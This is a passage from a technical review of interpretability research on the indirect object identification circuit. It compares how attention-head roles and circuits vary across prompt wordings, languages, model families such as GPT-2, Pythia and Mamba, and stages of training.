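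For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average trace had 85 nodes and 154 edges. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe each signal, based on the passages of ordinary text where it was strongest. They used a second model to test whether the description fitted those passages better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of 13,406 signals passed this test, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

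The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, and it uses a rule of thumb to set the threshold. It also explains why heads attend where they do, which isn't quite the same as explaining why the model gives its answer. But removing some of the signals measurably affected IOI performance while barely changing the residual stream.

### Clusters of circuits for different wordings

Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of the 15 original templates and the two name orders. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly and measured how much each pair of circuits differed. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of edges in two circuits, with each edge labelled by the direction it uses, the distance is

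$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits with 150 edges each, 100 of them shared, would have a distance of 0.5.

The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clean clusters by name order, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. Within each cluster, the wording of the template made no clear difference. The circuits in Pythia-160M formed many small clusters that matched the wording and showed little sign of the name order. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

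In GPT-2 small, many heads received similar signals in the most typical ABBA and BABA circuits. Name mover head 9.9 was the main exception. The signals that shaped its query pointed in partly opposite directions in the two circuits (their cosine similarity was negative), and those that shaped its keys were almost unrelated.

The typical BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to", which led head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". This agrees with evidence from Kissane and colleagues that head 8.6 can work by boosting a name that follows "and".

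In the typical ABBA prompt, Justin and Daniel are working at a house and Daniel gives someone a snack. The right answer, "Justin", is the first item in the pair, so the same signal can't pick it out. The descriptions for this prompt were vaguer, referring to parallel structures and to tokens that complete a sequence. The comparison involves only two prompts, which also differ in names and wording. Language models wrote the descriptions and helped select the important paths. The clusters are much better evidence that name order matters than the descriptions are of how it matters.

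Pythia's sensitivity to wording may come from small details. Franco and colleagues compared a prompt about working at a store with one about commuting to a station, which contains an extra "to". In both circuits, head 4.5 handles the repeated name. In the commuting circuit, it also acts on the second "to", and that signal passes through head 6.5 before reaching later layers. The two circuits were otherwise very similar. A prompt can therefore fall into a different cluster because it repeats an additional word, even if the model finds the answer in the same way.

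They found a similar mixture of reuse and variation in translated prompts. They tested the multilingual model mGPT on 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and mostly the same heads and MLPs appeared in all four languages. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, so some signals were shared across languages and others were specific to one. Differences between circuits correlated with differences in syntax (0.83) and with distance in the language family tree (0.88), but these correlations are very uncertain because four languages give only six pairs. In Gemma-2 2B the correlations were similar, but the circuits clustered by language rather than by name order.

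### Whether a circuit transfers to another wording

Rai and colleagues asked whether a circuit found on one wording still works on another. They compared ordinary ABBA and BABA prompts with four variations:

- a passive version, in which John "was given" a drink by someone
- a version with three people, in which two of them give a drink to the third
- the version with an inserted clause about Mary
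- a version with letters for names, in which Person X gives a drink to Person Y

For each kind of prompt, they found a circuit by EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. They then tested it on another kind and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit found on those prompts. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $i$ on prompts $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

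They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the variation they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

| Model | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 4 |

Of the four pairs that failed in both directions, three were ordinary names and letters, which failed in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters had a faithfulness of 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The fourth pair was the three-person version and the inserted clause in Llama, where one of the shortfalls was only 6.4 percentage points.

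The 14 one-way results are harder to interpret because a low score can mean the search found a poor circuit. The table shows this for GPT-2 small.

| Test prompts | Circuit found on these prompts | Circuit found on BABA prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BABA | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Passive | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Three people | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Inserted clause about Mary | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Letters for names | 0.83 | 0.77 |

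For the passive, three-person and inserted-clause prompts, the BABA circuit worked better than the circuit found from each set of prompts. For the other two sets, it worked nearly as well. So one circuit can cover most of these wordings, even though the search usually didn't find it from the other prompts.

The ABBA circuit, by contrast, scored 0.52 on BABA prompts. Rai and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they patched each edge exactly instead of estimating its effect. The ABBA circuit scored 0.54 on BABA prompts, while the BABA circuit scored 0.93 on ABBA prompts. The asymmetry may arise because the model processes BABA prompts with most of the mechanism it needs for ABBA prompts, plus an additional route such as the "second item" signal.

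In a passive sentence such as "John was given a drink by Mary", "Mary" is the giver and not the indirect object. Since the circuit succeeds on both active and passive prompts, it probably selects the name that hasn't been repeated, not the person who receives something.

### Circuits that ignore token positions

The search that Rai and colleagues used gives each edge a single score for all token positions, which is a weakness particularly when wordings vary. On DoubleIO prompts, an edge from a duplicate token head might contribute 0.5 at the second "John" and −0.4 at the second "Mary". The total would be 0.1, so the search could discard an edge that matters at both positions.

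Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this kind of cancellation on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges once by the sum of their signed scores across positions and once by the sum of the absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method from different samples of prompts. They also found the opposite error, in which an edge with small effects at many positions outranks an edge with a large effect at one.

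They solve this by scoring each edge separately at every position. They also score the connections between positions, by estimating the effect of patching a head's query at one token or its key or value at another. On a different task in GPT-2 small, completing a year, this gave circuits about as faithful as before with far fewer edges.

Prompts with different wordings don't line up token by token, so Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the place, and call the list of labels a schema. They add up an edge's scores within each span and then average over prompts, so they can combine prompts of different lengths. Language models can write the schemas and label the prompts, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from hand-designed schemas. For IOI, a schema could put the second "John" and the second "Mary" in separate spans,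 although scores could still cancel within a long span.

### When one circuit contains several mechanisms

A circuit can be faithful on several kinds of prompt even if it combines separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 small by mixing IOI with a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of names. The IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequences, and the sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than an empty circuit. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on each. The search had mostly combined the two separate circuits, since 39% of the new circuit's edges appeared only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit, 27% in both and 2% in neither.

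The 2022 circuit could have the same problem, because the researchers searched for it using a mixture of ABBA and BABA prompts. This objection applies less to the BABA circuit in the table above, which Rai and colleagues found without ABBA prompts.

Data-driven circuit discovery is a proposed method that groups the prompts first, to separate mechanisms before combining them. It scores every edge on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and then searches for one circuit per cluster. On a mixture of IOI and sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, this produced seven clusters, none of which contained both tasks. The IOI clusters partly followed the variations, with separate clusters for three people and for letters.

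For the four IOI pairs whose circuits transferred in neither direction, every cluster consisted mostly of one kind of prompt. But for pairs whose circuits transferred in at least one direction, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test further, not as proof of separate mechanisms.

### Several mechanisms or different inputs to the same heads

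Franco and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both interpret their results as evidence that models solve IOI by several mechanisms. But one set of heads could also perform the task in every case while receiving different inputs. This second interpretation fits the evidence better for ABBA and BABA prompts in GPT-2 small.

When Franco and colleagues compared circuits only by their heads and MLPs, the prompts separated less clearly than when they also compared the connections and the directions they use, so the difference is mostly in the signals. We would also expect a negative cosine similarity at head 9.9 if a single position signal took one value when John comes first and the opposite value when Mary does. Merullo and colleagues had already shown that varying one number in the output of head 8.10 can make head 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name.

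The 2022 experiments on the S-inhibition heads give more direct evidence that the two name orders share at least part of a mechanism. Moving these heads' outputs from a prompt with one name order into a prompt with the other made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. If the mechanisms were unrelated, the name movers should have been unable to use the moved outputs.

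Results from a wider range of sentences also suggest that different wordings lead to a common representation of the answer. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a search for a small set of directions, called a core, that carries the choice between the two names. The search used 165 sentence frames, and the tests included 27 new frames with new names as well as the 15 original templates. Removing the core lowered the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.55 (chance is 0.5), while removing random directions left it at 1. Different heads could still produce the shared representation for different sentences.

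Some of the variation involves different heads. Franco and colleagues found that head 3.2 in the BABA circuit received almost the same signal as head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. Even on ordinary prompts, Zhang and colleagues had to add heads outside the 2022 circuit to explain how the object affects the inhibition signal. A fixed list of 26 heads is therefore too rigid, even if the main roles stay the same.

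The evidence for a separate mechanism is stronger for prompts with letters, because those circuits didn't transfer in either direction in any of the three models. Their edges also overlapped less, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.30 to 0.39, compared with 0.58 for circuits found on two halves of the same data. But these prompts change more than the names. Each one ends in "Person", a word that has already come before every letter, so an induction head at END could attend directly to the letters, and name movers might then contribute less to the answer. Rai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, because they compared edges and faithfulness, not the roles of individual heads.

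## The same head roles in other tasks, languages, models and stages of training

Whether the IOI circuit exists elsewhere depends on what counts as the same circuit. The narrowest claim is that a model uses the same heads across tasks or languages. This claim makes sense only within one model, because head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has no fixed counterpart in a model trained separately. A broader claim is that other models have heads with the same roles, such as heads that pass the tests for name movers. The broadest claim is that other models follow the same three-step algorithm, which they could carry out with very different components.

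### A second task in GPT-2 medium

In a 2023 study of circuit reuse, Merullo and colleagues repeated the backward search on GPT-2 medium. They found the same chain of roles, from mover heads back through three inhibition heads to duplicate token and induction heads.

The main difference was the negative mover, head 19.1. It attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score, which helps the model answer correctly, unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. It affected the logit difference more than any other head did.

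They then searched for the circuit the model uses for a different task. Each prompt gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" appeared earlier, and mover heads copy a colour to the output, as they copy a name in IOI. Between these steps, the model relies on what Merullo and colleagues call content gatherer heads instead of inhibition heads. Content gatherer heads bring information from the question to the last token and direct the mover heads' attention. Blocking their attention to the question lowered accuracy to 35%, while doing the same to random heads in those layers left it at about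 50%.

Of the 32 most important heads for the coloured objects task, 25 were also among the most important for IOI, an overlap of 78%. This figure depends on counting the top 2% of heads at each step as important, and there is no standard rule for choosing that cutoff. Some other tasks share less with IOI. A task about choosing a later year shared only 3 of its 18 components, and a task about capital cities shared 4 of 16, where all 4 were mover heads.

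The overlap in specific heads also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task and found five in common in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. The roles carried over better than the rankings, since even in GPT-2 XL five of the ten heads from the IOI list behaved as movers or negative movers on both tasks.

### Repairing the coloured-objects circuit

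On the coloured objects task, the inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they gave the mover heads no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
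| All four | 93.7% |

The rise in accuracy is unsurprising in itself, because the researchers used their knowledge of the wrong answers to set what the heads attended to. Head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours would raise accuracy.

The mover heads' response is better evidence. After the change to the inhibition heads, the movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads can therefore steer the movers away from colours as well as names, even though the model doesn't normally use this connection well on the second task. One of the inhibition heads, 12.3, also affects the logits directly, but too weakly to explain the whole improvement.

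### English and Chinese

BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, ranks the right name above the wrong one on 100% of English IOI prompts and 95% of Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each head made a large contribution to the residual stream. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, and 0.48 between English IOI and an English task about verb tenses. Some of the overlap between languages therefore comes from heads that are useful for many tasks.

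Path patching and the tests for individual roles then identified nearly the same heads in the same roles in both languages. This supports the narrowest claim. However, heads that work in several languages can still receive language-specific signals, as Franco and colleagues found in mGPT.

Heads can play the same roles in models trained separately on the two languages, although such models can't share heads in this sense. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a small Chinese model with the same architecture. CPM-distilled gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on 84.5% of prompts, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2 small. Both models had the chain of head roles that runs from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one.

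The Chinese model had no negative name movers, however. Instead, it had a copy suppression head that reads directly from the duplicate token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name. Like head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, this head supports the right answer. The harmful negative name movers in GPT-2 small therefore seem to be a feature of some models rather than a necessary part of an IOI circuit.

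The verb task involves a grammatical difference, since only English marks the past tense on the verb. In Qwen2-0.5B, one head that copies the verb was active in both languages, while another that promotes past-tense forms was often active only in English. The rest of the circuit was the same in both languages.

### Pythia models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of models released with many checkpoints, or intermediate versions saved during training. At the end of training, models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters all used name movers, S-inhibition heads and heads that detect the repeated name.

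Copy suppression heads helped in these models too. They act when the model is already predicting both names, and they lower its prediction of the name that has occurred more often. The broad algorithm was the same across the family, but the circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads and relied on induction heads to detect the repetition, while larger models used both.

Comparing lists of components is a poor way to decide whether two models share an algorithm. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that copies a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure in ways that looked like specialisation, but they carried out the same computation.

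In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) proposed a way to compare two models' algorithms without describing them. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a model's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as expected if the two models were interchangeable.

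On a simple task with hand-written transformers, the test separated methods that sort numbers from methods that count them. On IOI, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This suggests that the families differ in the details of how they solve the task, even though the same three-step summary fits both. The evidence isn't conclusive, because models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use.

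### Larger and newer models

Two studies from 2026 look at IOI in models with up to 7 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. Both remove heads and measure how much performance drops. Neither uses path patching, so they reveal less about how the heads are connected.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, chose heads by their attention patterns and replaced each group's outputs with averages. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the right name was the model's top prediction. Unlike the other two models, OLMoE has many alternative MLPs in each layer, and each token uses only a few of them.

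| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads mattered most in each model, and Xu concludes that the method for finding circuits transfers between models but the circuit itself doesn't. In Pythia 1B, removing the previous token heads lowered accuracy on IOI but didn't affect accuracy on the task about years, so the drop on IOI doesn't simply reflect general damage to the model.

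The table is weaker evidence that the other roles are missing, because other heads may compensate for the removed ones, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. In Pythia 1B, removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points and the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. Removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, so the name movers evidently matter once those heads are removed. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

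Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues had earlier found 99.3%. The gap is unexplained, and it casts doubt on the measurements unless the prompts differ in some important way.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads must be removed to eliminate 80% of the logit difference. Removing one head was enough in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, while Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters required removing between two and five. Venkatesh attributes the gap to grouped query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and in which several heads share keys and values. However, the two families also differ in training data and tokenizers.

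A head can be critical to IOI without carrying out the whole task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the single critical head is in the first layer, and removing all of that layer's attention also destroyed the models' ability to recall facts. The head probably does some basic processing that most tasks need. To determine its role in IOI, researchers would have to trace which later heads use its output and what they use it for.

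### A model without attention heads

Mamba is a recurrent model, so it reads text one token at a time and updates a hidden state after each one. Each layer also has a short convolution, which combines the current token with the three before it. The hidden state and the convolution move information between positions, as attention heads do in a transformer.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) tested a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which got about 96% of the paper's prompts right. The prompts had three names because two made the task too simple. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the right answer is "Lucas".

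The researchers blocked every layer from moving prompt-specific information between tokens, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. They repeated this for different templates and counterfactual prompts. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, while only 18% of the sets included layer 0.

Further patching showed that the convolution in layer 39 shifts information about each name to the next token. Adding and subtracting average activations in the vectors that this layer reads could also make the model output a different name, which suggests that the layer stores names as directions. It used different directions for a name's first and second mentions.

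Layer 39 writes its result at the last token, as a name mover does. But the study didn't establish how the model chooses between the names or what layer 15 does. The methods for finding circuits work on Mamba, but it is still unknown whether Mamba follows the same algorithm as GPT-2.

### How the roles develop during training

Early in training, Pythia models get worse at IOI before they get better. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that after 2,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-160M ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 31.7% of prompts, with a mean logit difference of −0.75, even as its predictions of ordinary text kept improving. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine other training runs checked at this size, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights.

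Missing information about the repetition doesn't seem to cause the model's failure. *Detection Without Suppression*, a 2026 workshop paper, trained a simple classifier on the activations at S2 to tell whether the name had occurred before. It was right 99% of the time when the model's accuracy on IOI was 41%. However, the same kind of classifier reached about 89% on a model with random weights, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. The classifier's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

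Patching gives more direct evidence. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at S2 with those from a prompt without a repeated name, the logit difference rose by 0.94 during the dip. After the model had recovered, the same replacement lowered it by 4.13. They got nearly the same changes with random vectors of the same length. The changes therefore come from removing the original content of S2, which hurts the model during the dip but is essential after it recovers.

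They trace the dip to two abilities that develop at different times. A set of copying heads was already raising the score of the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages raised the logit difference by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, and by smaller amounts in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. To confirm that the heads copy names, the researchers changed only the values the heads read at S1 to those of the other name, and the heads' output shifted towards that name.

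At the lowest point, head 8.9 in Pythia-160M, which later suppresses the repeated name, had barely started to work. It put less than 1% of its attention from END on S2. That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. The head attends like an S-inhibition head, but its output also lowers the repeated name's logit directly, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied this one head's weights from the fully trained model into the early one. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, and accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. This closed 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. Copying the equivalent head closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. The late development of suppression explains much of the dip, but the final performance also depends on other changes.

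The effect of patching also reversed during the training of two GPT-2 models and OLMo 1B, although the researchers didn't trace the full mechanism in these models. They also don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training data.

### Roles that outlast their heads

Individual heads can change roles after the circuit has formed. Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and the model's performance stayed stable.

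To check whether the algorithm had changed, they measured the links between groups of heads at successive checkpoints. For example, they patched the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers and divided the effect by that of patching the input from all earlier heads. The name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the output, and the other links generally accounted for more than 50%. None of these shares shifted dramatically when heads changed roles.

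This is good evidence that roles can persist without particular heads. The evidence about the algorithm is less complete, because a share of just over half leaves room for changes elsewhere. The measurements started only after every role had appeared, so they don't conflict with the reversal earlier in training. A description in terms of roles can hold for most of training, though not from its beginning, while a list of heads describes one checkpoint.

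### Two heads are enough for a simpler version

A model doesn't need all seven roles to solve the bare logical problem. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers without MLPs on sequences of three names between two markers, such as "John Mary Mary", where the answer is "John". With six names, there are only 60 possible sequences.

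A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in the same layer, it got every sequence right. The first head raises the scores of both names, and the second pushes towards the right name and away from the wrong one. If the two contributions are equally strong, the wrong name cancels out:

$$(\text{John} + \text{Mary}) + (\text{John} - \text{Mary}) = 2\,\text{John}$$

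The model can do this without detecting any repetition. The third name is always in the same place and always wrong, so the second head can attend there and lower the score of whichever name is there. A single layer can't shift its attention between the first two names depending on the third, because the query at the end marker never changes and each key depends only on its own name and position. This conflicts with Adhikari's additional description of the second head as picking out the unrepeated name among the first two.

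The fixed layout also explains why one layer is enough here. The argument that a single layer of attention probably couldn't do IOI applies to real sentences, where the second "John" can be almost anywhere and the model has to find it first. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without information about positions, accuracy fell to about 70%.

A two-layer model with one head per layer learned a solution closer to the one in GPT-2 small, in which the first head's output helps determine where the second attends. Removing that output from the second head's queries eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. Removing it from the values reduced accuracy almost as much, while removing it from the keys reduced accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

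Adhikari suggests that circuits in pretrained models are more complex because they have to serve many tasks at once. This is plausible for induction and previous token heads, which are useful in all kinds of text. But the tiny models also had a much easier task. They were trained on every sequence that could come up, so they never had to handle a new name or a different sentence.
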